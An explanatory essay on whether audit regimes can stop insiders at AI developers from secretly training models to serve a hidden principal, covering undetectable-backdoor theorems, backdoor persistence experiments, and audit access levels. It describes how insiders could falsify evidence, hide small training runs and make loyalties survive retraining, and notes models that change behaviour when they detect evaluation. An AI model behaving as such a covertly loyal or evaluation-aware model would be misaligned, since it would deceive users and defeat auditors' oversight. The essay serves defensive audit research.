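# Whether any audit regime could stop a determined insider with privileged access to an AI developer's systems

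## What an audit for secret loyalties is meant to catch, and who counts as an insider

An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it, without disclosing this, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, which researchers call the principal. Governments and businesses now depend on a small number of AI models, and they may ask outside auditors to confirm that those models serve no hidden principal. An audit regime for this purpose consists of the auditors, their access rights, the developer's records and approval requirements, and the channels for employees to report wrongdoing.

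The people best placed to create a secret loyalty work for the company under audit. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an AI developer's systems, from an engineer to the chief executive, and the most senior insiders may also decide what the auditors see. Whether an audit regime could stop an insider depends partly on how developers build models.

### How developers build a frontier model

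A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, gets its behavior from a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that this makes tampering harder to find than in ordinary software, where a security tool can flag an altered line of code.

The training pipeline is the sequence of data, code, computing runs and approvals that produces the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages. In the first, staff collect data, much of it from the public internet, and filter it. Whoever controls this stage decides what the model will learn from and knows what the filters let through. Outsiders can plant material on public websites, but they cannot tell whether it will pass the filters.

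Pretraining comes next. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's weights as it processes billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to use it. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Control over computing resources is most useful to an insider at this stage, and it remains useful afterward, because someone who can open checkpoints and start training runs can train a saved copy further on material that colleagues have never seen.

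In post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful assistant by training it on selected examples of good answers, then rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. This takes less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labor. Most of the data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne expect such tampering to succeed more often than planting material on the web, because an insider can study the filters first. They also suspect, though they haven't measured it, that developers vet this data less strictly than web data.

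Developers then combine the model with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other tools. An insider who controls this stage can change how the product behaves without altering the weights, and an auditor who examines only the weights would miss those changes.

Developers tend to use a model internally before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public version's safety filters. An insider who controls which checkpoint goes to whom could in principle give customers a different checkpoint from the one the auditors saw. Developers also keep training models after release, so an audit completed in March does not cover the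 updated version that customers use in June.

### What makes a loyalty secret

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They distinguish this from overt loyalty, which a developer might write into the model's published rules, where customers, competitors and regulators can respond to it. They also distinguish it from misalignment that emerges by accident in training, which has no principal behind it.

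Intent can be hard to infer from behavior. In July 2025, Grok 4 systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built it, before answering some politically sensitive questions, a case that Kwon and colleagues mention. xAI described the behavior as unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, but an auditor who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling whether it was intended.

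Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes (Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI). Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. Action-space breadth is how far the model works out for itself what to do. Suppose that an engineer wants a cooking assistant to favor Olivar, an invented brand of olive oil. The loyalty could take any of these forms:

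| | The engineer fixes the action | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Whenever a user asks for pesto, the assistant names Olivar in the recipe. | Whenever a user asks for pesto, the assistant does whatever seems likely to help Olivar: it might praise the brand, double the oil or criticize a rival. |
| **Broad activation** | In every conversation about food, the assistant adds the same sentence recommending Olivar. | In every conversation, the assistant looks for openings. It steers a dinner party toward fried food, suggests that a restaurant owner change suppliers, and stays neutral when the user seems to be testing it. |

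The pesto rule with a fixed action resembles what security researchers call a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Joe Kwon writes in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* (2026) that someone who plants a backdoor specifies a behavior, while someone who creates a secret loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to find behaviors that serve it. To find the pesto rule, an auditor has to happen to test a prompt about pesto. The freest version has no single trigger, so the auditor has to notice a slight bias across thousands of ordinary conversations.

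Kwon argued that a broad secret loyalty probably takes more training data than a backdoor, because the model has to pursue a goal in situations the data never covered. A commenter objected that a large model already knows who the well-known principals are, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave, so little remains to teach. Kwon agreed about the knowledge but held that a lasting disposition to act on it is still harder to instill than a backdoor, and called the size of the gap an open empirical question. Researchers have so far demonstrated narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained test models to favor a chosen politician under one private condition.

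Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for a principal without any trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to do this, but that judgment may not hold for long. By November 2026, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues had reported in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior in response. The cooking assistant in its most troublesome form would need this ability, among others.

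### Why the concern began with coups

The worry about secret loyalties took shape in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which asks how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a state. It argues that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and that their refusal to do so has been an important check on power. Replacing them with AI systems that obeyed one person would remove that check. In a democracy, a military system openly loyal to one person would attract scrutiny, but a secretly loyal one could pass the military's tests and act later.

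Insiders at AI developers are so important to this scenario because, once AI systems build their own successors, a loyalty in one generation can pass to the next. A chief executive could instruct the company's internal research models to make future models loyal, and the loyalty might eventually reach a military system the executive had never touched. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore warn that an audit at the time of purchase could come too late. By then a compromised internal model might already be working to get its successors through the tests.

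They acknowledged that the scenario needs AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and wide use of autonomous systems by governments and armed forces. The second condition is now closer to being met. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, note that the US Department of War runs AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. But widespread use of AI tools is still some way from an autonomous force that could surround a capital on one person's order.

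Banerjee and Aarne approach the subject from information security, where "integrity" means keeping a system free of secret or unauthorized changes. They think the theft of model weights has received growing attention, but tampering has received much less than it deserves. Several of their examples are far less extreme than a coup, such as software that leads intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, or a coding model that plants weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They also single out executives, suggesting that a sudden leap in capability might tempt a chief executive to instill a secret loyalty and use it to shape public policy and opinion. One can reject the coup scenario and still want audits, but the scenario explains why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask for protections that hold against a company's own senior executives, which are unusual in corporate security.

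### Five kinds of insider

The US government definitions that Pistillo, Stix and colleagues collect describe an insider as someone with authorized access, which can include a special understanding of the organization as well as a password. These definitions also cover careless insiders, but a secret loyalty is deliberate by definition, so only intentional insiders matter here, although colleagues may unwittingly help them.

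The weakest kind of insider is the lone engineer, who has only one person's access and expertise and works in systems that colleagues share. Still, junior staff who work on training work directly with the data, code and weights, and Banerjee and Aarne observe that their actions draw less attention than an executive's would. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program, notes that insiders don't need the elaborate break-in that an outsider does, and cites an intern's alleged sabotage of a training run.

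An employee recruited by a foreign state may hold the same job, with an intelligence service supplying money, technical help and time. States seek such access by recruiting insiders and by applying deceptively for remote jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic amended its safety policy to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Delaney and colleagues quote its February 2026 statement that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The standard mainly addresses weight theft, but a person who can defeat the controls on copying a model is likely to be a serious threat to its integrity as well.

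Members of a colluding group can cover several stages of the pipeline and approve one another's changes, which defeats a simple rule that a second person must sign off. But each added member is another person who might make a mistake or confess.

Executives may not need an accomplice. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it required so much technical work. They expected automation to remove that obstacle, and it has been shrinking quickly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that AI agents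 write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, with roughly 30,000 agents at work at any one time. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the major decisions on whether to train or deploy a model. An executive can therefore direct far more work than before with fewer human witnesses. The monitors might flag a suspicious instruction in the agents' transcripts, but that helps only if the executive does not also control the monitors.

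A government that directs the company has the most power of all. It acts through the people it instructs, and can demand special access on grounds of national security. Unlike any executive, it can also classify the evidence or change the law that governs the auditors. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies may resist, so its power depends largely on whether "the government" means a whole state or one faction within it.

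A determined insider, at any of these levels, has patience, knows the controls and accepts personal risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in a guide for nuclear facilities that it has since revised, warned that insiders can combine access, authority and knowledge to get around protective measures, and have more opportunities than outsiders to select the most vulnerable target. A patient insider can also wait for a rushed release or a lax reviewer. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecution under US espionage law where a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold. Even an insider willing to go to prison gains nothing from a loyalty that the company removes the following week.

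### Three meanings of "stop"

A regime prevents a secret loyalty if the insider fails to put it into a model. It detects one in time if the insider succeeds but someone finds the loyalty, or the tampering behind it, before the loyalty does serious harm. It deters one if the insider weighs the chances and never tries.

The cooking assistant shows how an audit regime can succeed at some of these and fail at others. Suppose the company lets engineers start post-training runs on their own authority. Every two weeks an outside auditor compares the log of runs with the list of approved projects, and no model reaches customers until the auditor has finished. One evening an engineer trains the assistant on several hundred conversations that praise Olivar. Nothing blocks the run, and by morning the assistant favors the brand. Ten days later the auditor finds a run that matches no approved project.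 The company discards the checkpoint, goes back to an earlier one and dismisses the engineer. A vinegar maker had offered money to a colleague, who hears what happened and turns the offer down. The regime did not prevent the run, but it detected the loyalty before any customer used the model, and it deterred the colleague.

The ten days did this company no harm because a cooking assistant does not train its own successor. At a developer where models do much of the research, a secret loyalty could reach the next generation of models in that time, and discarding one checkpoint would no longer be enough. The engineer also could not edit the log or replace the auditor, as an executive might.

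Deterrence may matter most against powerful people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many safeguards. They still expect safeguards to lower the risk substantially, in part because leaders might only consider seizing power when they see a clear opportunity. That is plausible but hard to check, since there is no record of attempts that were deterred. Prevention and detection are easier to test because a trusted team can try to tamper with a model and see whether anyone notices. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organize such exercises.

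## The argument that an insider can always evade an outside audit

The auditor of the cooking assistant caught the engineer because the log of training runs was accurate. An executive could have altered it first, and this possibility leads to a general argument against outside audits:

1. An audit rests on evidence. Auditors judge a developer by the records, test results, interviews and models that reach them.
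2. The insider controls how the developer produces that evidence.
3. The insider knows the audit procedure and can choose when to act.
4. The insider can therefore show the auditor what an honest developer would have shown.

If all of this holds, the auditor will reach the same verdict whether or not the model has a secret loyalty. A better test would not help, because the argument depends on how much of the evidence the insider controls, not on the auditor's skill. Basic probability can express that dependence exactly.

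### The limit on any test

Engineers forget to register runs and servers lose entries, so an auditor will find gaps in some honest developers' logs. The evidence therefore follows one probability distribution when the developer is honest and another when it is dishonest. Total variation distance, written d, measures how far apart the two are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible findings, between a set's probability under one distribution and its probability under the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no finding could come from both.

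A test amounts to a choice of which findings will raise the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability of those findings when the developer is honest, and the detection rate is their probability when it is dishonest. No set of findings has a difference larger than d, so:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d

Suppose that audits of training logs turn out as follows (the figures are invented):

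| What the auditor finds | Honest developer | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 80% | 50% |
| One gap | 15% | 15% |
| Several gaps | 5% | 35% |

The rows differ by 30, 0 and 30 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is another way to calculate d, so d = 0.3. An auditor who raises the alarm over several gaps accuses 5% of honest developers and catches 35% of dishonest ones. With this evidence, no test with 5% false alarms can catch more. Raising the alarm over even one gap would catch 50% but accuse 20% of honest developers.

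With some kinds of evidence, an auditor cannot reach this limit. For example, if dishonest developers left one gap 30% of the time and several gaps 20% of the time, d would still be 0.3, but the best test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only 20% of dishonest developers.

More computing power cannot raise the ceiling on an auditor's detection rate. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses total variation distance, d, because it limits what any algorithm can detect, including algorithms that nobody has invented yet. An insider who can *always* evade an audit is one who can reduce d to 0. An auditor with a 5% false alarm rate would then catch 5% of dishonest developers, which is no better than accusing developers at random.

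### Thompson's compiler and undetectable backdoors

Two well-known results from computer science seem to support the argument. The older one comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Ken Thompson (1984), who helped create the Unix operating system. Thompson described tampering with a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. The compiler would have let him log in to any system that used it, but anyone who read the human-written code of the compiler or the login program would have found nothing wrong.

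Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use code they have reason to distrust, and that tampering gets harder to find at lower levels of a system. An auditor who reads an AI developer's training code is in a similar position, because the resulting weights may not be the ones the code should have produced. Thompson suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, but that is little help to an auditor investigating those people.

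The newer result is a theorem from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans, and the company builds in a backdoor so that anyone with a secret key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly. They proved that a company can do this with any training procedure and leave an auditor who can only query the model no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

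"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a stronger result for certain simple networks. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from an honest one, provided that some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. The dishonest company can use the agreed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers that go into training. The two kinds of model may still be far apart in total variation distance, in which case a test that distinguishes them exists in principle but would take impossibly long to run. A real auditor can therefore do much worse than the ceiling set by that distance.

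Goldwasser and colleagues called the stronger result a proof of concept. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of an already trained model follow no such known distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that, in one of the 2022 designs, people without the key can efficiently find more powerful alterations than the key provides.

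*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theorem to a much wider class of models, including language models. But the extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. This is still far too slow for practical use, and honest developers would have to scramble their models too.

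The result that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 holds for deep networks and against auditors with unlimited computing power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and that training never changes.
- The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs by very much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

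Frontier language models do not meet the first condition, because developers train the first layer along with the rest. This backdoor also lets its owner do no more than make two different inputs look almost identical to the model, which is much less than making the model serve a politician.

None of these theorems covers secret loyalties in general. The backdoor in the loan model stays hidden because only someone with the key can produce the inputs that activate it. A loyalty that needs a password could hide in the same way. But Kwon, in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, is mainly concerned with loyalties that have no fixed trigger. Such a loyalty has to affect the model's answers to ordinary requests, which an auditor can make too. The auditor may still miss the bias, but cryptography does not guarantee that they will.

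### Evidence outside the insider's control

For d to be 0, the insider has to control every channel through which evidence reaches the auditor. Thompson's tampered compiler shows how hard this can be. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, he later confirmed that he had planted it inside his company. Someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, and rebuilt it from lower-level code, which happened to remove the tampering. Thompson had hidden his change from anyone who read the code, but he had not thought about the file's size. Programmers have since developed a deliberate check, diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to test the first.

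An audit of an AI developer can draw on many more channels of evidence than an audit of a compiler can. A cloud company may keep its own records of the computing power it supplied. Colleagues remember conversations, customers keep old versions of the model, and millions of people see how it behaves. A chief executive controls much more of this evidence than a lone engineer, who controls almost none, but usually doesn't control the cloud company's records. A government might be able to demand those as well.

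One such channel can make a large difference. Suppose an executive has made the company's own records perfect, so that d = 0 for everything inside the company, but the cloud company's bill shows unexplained computing for 40% of dishonest developers and 2% of honest ones. An auditor who looks only at the bill then catches 40% of dishonest developers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, so d for the evidence as a whole is at least 0.38. Extra evidence can never reduce d, because the auditor can ignore it.

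The stronger 2022 theorem has the same weakness, since the dishonest trainer has to control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say the bank could supply these numbers itself, or have several servers generate them together, in which case one honest server would be enough. The bank would also need proof that the company had run the agreed algorithm, which takes much more work to produce than the training itself. They warn that this approach suits a company that only rents out computing power, and is much harder to apply to one that also provides the expertise. A frontier AI developer provides that expertise when it chooses the data and the methods.

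The premise about knowledge and timing is also questionable. An insider can choose when to tamper with a model, but the loyalty has to stay in the model afterward to be useful. Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints in a year, 30 of them contain the loyalty, and the auditor picks 10 at random. The auditor has about a 98% chance of picking at least one of the 30, and knowing the procedure in advance does not help the insider avoid this. The developer still has to hand over the real checkpoints, and the auditor has to recognize the loyalty in them.

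### Making a loyalty last

An insider who deceives the auditor still fails if the loyalty disappears before it is useful. Two of the researchers who proved the 2022 theorem have since looked for ways to remove backdoors that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs we cannot see.

One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for a sum, the user breaks the problem into random smaller ones, combines the answers, and repeats this several times. The majority answer is almost always right, although the user never learns which inputs were corrupted. The method has been proven to work where the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, but nobody has shown that advice about politics or cooking follows one.

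Ordinary training is a cruder way to remove hidden behavior from a model, and developers do a lot of it for other reasons. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behavior in three coding models, which at first produced it whenever the trigger appeared. After training on examples of normal programming work, the models produced it 8%, 20% and 7% of the time. Subsequent reinforcement learning, in which the models practiced tasks and received rewards for success, barely changed these figures. The researchers also found that an attacker who prepares for the later training can preserve far more of the behavior.

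Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, faced the same problem when they tried to build models that would reliably conceal what they knew about software flaws, so that researchers could practice getting the information out. Most models of this kind stopped concealing information after brief training on unrelated material. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate is one effective way to end the concealment. Finke and colleagues hardened their own model against such training, and it kept concealing information for longer, though they rate its resistance as only partial.

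Further training can erode good behavior as well. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) gave more training on generic examples to two models that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misconduct. At the worst point, one had lost 88% of the improvement. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the principles behind the behavior, had lost 39%. These were single runs, so the exact figures may not replicate, but they suggest that a disposition lasts longer when training has established it more thoroughly. That would favor an insider with access to several stages of the pipeline over one who can make only a single late change.

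A loyalty added at the very end of training would avoid most of this erosion, but only until the next update. An insider could also use a result from Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved in 2022 that any network can be converted into an equivalent one that the usual training method does not change. At a company that keeps improving its models, however, coworkers would soon wonder why further training had no effect on this one.

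The loyalty must also do what the insider intended. A model that is supposed to favor one politician might learn to favor the whole party, or to be dishonest in general, and either could expose the loyalty. Experiments have so far found little of this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested models of three sizes on new conversations. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should have, at most 1 in 40 where the private condition was absent, and at most 1 in 100 where a different politician stood to benefit. But a simpler form of training produced a loyalty that extended to other politicians in up to 19 of 100 conversations.

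Reliability was a bigger problem than spillover. When an automated auditor that already knew the principal and the condition talked to the models, the loyalty appeared in only 40% to 50% of conversations. Training the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, while Lamerton and Roger could teach one of the models to respond to a set phrase every time with fewer than 1,000 examples. An insider training the loyalty would therefore have more to hide. This gives a first answer to Kwon's question about the size of the gap, for small models and one training method.

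### Help from AI research assistants

These difficulties may not last, because automation is already reducing the technical work needed to train a secret loyalty into a model. An insider could ask an AI research assistant to try many versions of the training, measure which loyalties survive and correct the ones that misfire. Zhan and colleagues made a planted behavior last longer, which suggests that these methods can still improve a lot. It would be unwise to base an audit regime on loyalties staying fragile.

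But an insider who relies on an assistant also creates new evidence. Monitors might flag the instruction, and every trial uses computing that someone may have to account for. The assistant might also refuse, unless it is a helpful-only version. Auditors can use assistants too, for example to plant loyalties in test copies of a model and study the traces those loyalties leave.

If the loyalty is to reach later models, auditors have more evidence to find. Kwon notes that a loyal model can give biased advice almost anywhere, but it can pass its loyalty on only by interfering with the data, decisions or weights that shape its successors. Auditors can monitor these predictable places, provided that the monitoring systems are not already compromised. AI assistants make the loyalty easier to create, but the insider still has to control the evidence.

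An audit that caught every dishonest developer and never accused an honest one would need d = 1. The evasion argument rules that out, because an insider with enough access will sometimes manage to look honest, so no auditor can be certain that a model has no secret loyalty. But the argument does not show that d is 0, or even small. A 35% chance of discovery might be enough to deter an executive with a career to lose. The premises do not determine the value of d, and only trials with deliberate tampering can measure it.

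## What outside auditors can see, and what company leaders can withhold

The terms of an audit partly determine how much of the evidence an insider controls. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model sees little that the developer has not arranged, while one who has spent years inside the company, with access to its computing records, sees much more that an insider would have to falsify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a four-grade scale for these differences. The grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

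### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access (queries only) to several versions of a model; signed statements and a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews key staff | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
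| **AAL-2** (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; computing records | Repeats some of the company's own tests; checks that customers get the model under audit | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3** (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access (weights and internal workings) to every model; training data; detailed logs; any process or decision | Monitors continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
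| **AAL-4** (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities | Has several independent teams verify the results; tests the hardware; attacks the verification system to find its weaknesses | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are very uncertain, but even the highest are small beside the cost of training a frontier model. The bigger obstacle is probably that the higher audit levels aren't ready. In January 2026 auditors could already work at AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 was therefore still a research goal when they described it,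 and no developer could have commissioned an audit at that level.

An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word. Suppose the makers of the cooking assistant commission an AAL-1 audit, and the chief executive signs a statement that the company has disclosed every training run. Both an honest and a dishonest executive would sign it, so the statement adds nothing to d, the distance in the evasion argument between the evidence from honest and dishonest developers. It may still have legal value, since prosecutors can use a false statement later.

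At AAL-2 the auditor gathers evidence directly, but only from samples. If the company logged 2,000 training runs last year and one of them instilled the loyalty, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of reading that one. The auditor has no chance of finding it if the insider kept that run out of the log. Sampling checkpoints would give better odds than sampling logged runs.

An AAL-3 auditor sees all the logs, and Brundage and colleagues expect this level to reveal most concealment. One important limit is that the auditor may not catch a small training run, which could be enough to create a secret loyalty. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-3 auditor concluding that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed threshold. Lamerton and Roger used 60,000 conversations, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining, so a threshold designed to catch the secret training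 of a whole new model could miss a run that small.

The other limit is that AAL-3 assumes the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent. A chief executive who directs the security team may be able to interfere with the monitoring, and colluding staff may be able to give auditors consistent false accounts. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected a company to exploit every chance to deceive would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. An audit for secret loyalties has to assume roughly that level of deception.

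At AAL-4, auditors no longer assume good faith. They look for small hidden training runs as well as large ones, and the separate teams share no systems or staff, so corrupting one does not corrupt the others. Hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers give auditors evidence that does not pass through management.

The scale was not designed with secret loyalties in mind. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, failures of information security, and social harms such as addiction. A secret loyalty ordered by the chief executive fits none of these neatly, because the behavior is intended and the person responsible is in charge of the company's security. Even a high-level audit could overlook the possibility unless its terms named it.

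### What developers have allowed since January 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done much of the deeper work since the scale appeared. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside those companies. The pilot examined the companies' internal use of AI, as audits from AAL-2 upward should, but its assessment window lasted only a month.

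OpenAI then tried deeper access for a shorter time. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They could talk to some technical staff and read internal code and documents on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers had no way to tell whether anything was missing. The access was close to AAL-2, but the duration and the narrow subject were closer to AAL-1.

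Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, another METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument using only the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

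The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. They led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and, to its credit, did neither, but a less scrupulous company with the same rights could have kept the criticism private.

This review is at AAL-1 at most. An AAL-2 auditor would receive documents like an internal risk report, but would also check them against logs, tests and interviews. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's account. That account contains very little about secret loyalties. In the public version, the claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low takes up less than a page.

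METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also said that these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's work on this one question was at roughly AAL-2.

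Anthropic redacted parts of the research, and this time METR could disclose that. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. This is a smaller problem than withholding evidence from the auditor, because METR had seen the findings and could take them into account. But without all the reasons for METR's conclusions, other experts can't check whether they were right.

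The most ambitious arrangement began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like" access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content.

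Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of the risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

The METR arrangement matches AAL-3 in ongoing presence but not in reach. AAL-3 would give several auditors white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything, and a separate body would inspect their work. Using the company's risk teams as the standard for access is also a problem, because a chief executive who was secretly training a loyal model would hide it from those teams first. Outside evaluators would then see the same incomplete records unless they had access that the risk teams lack.

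Even with better access, auditors would lack an established method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. She says there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make structured claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. She was writing about losing control of AI, but auditors face a similar problem with secret loyalties. They could make it easier by asking for narrower claims. It is very hard to check that a model is loyal to nobody, so auditors could instead ask the company to state that "these 2,000 runs are all the training this checkpoint received", which is a claim about records.

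### Audits and inspections under the law

METR has seen only what developers agreed to let it see. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will instead require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first US state law to require such audits.

An annual audit could reach AAL-2 if the auditor spent months on it, sampled the logs and interviewed staff across the company. If the auditor mostly read policies and collected signed statements, the audit would be AAL-1 under a legal mandate. No annual audit could reach AAL-3 on its own, because a company could train a loyalty into a model and release the model between two visits. The main gain from a mandate is that developers can no longer decline to be audited.

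Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier language models. The Act lets it demand documents and evaluate models, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

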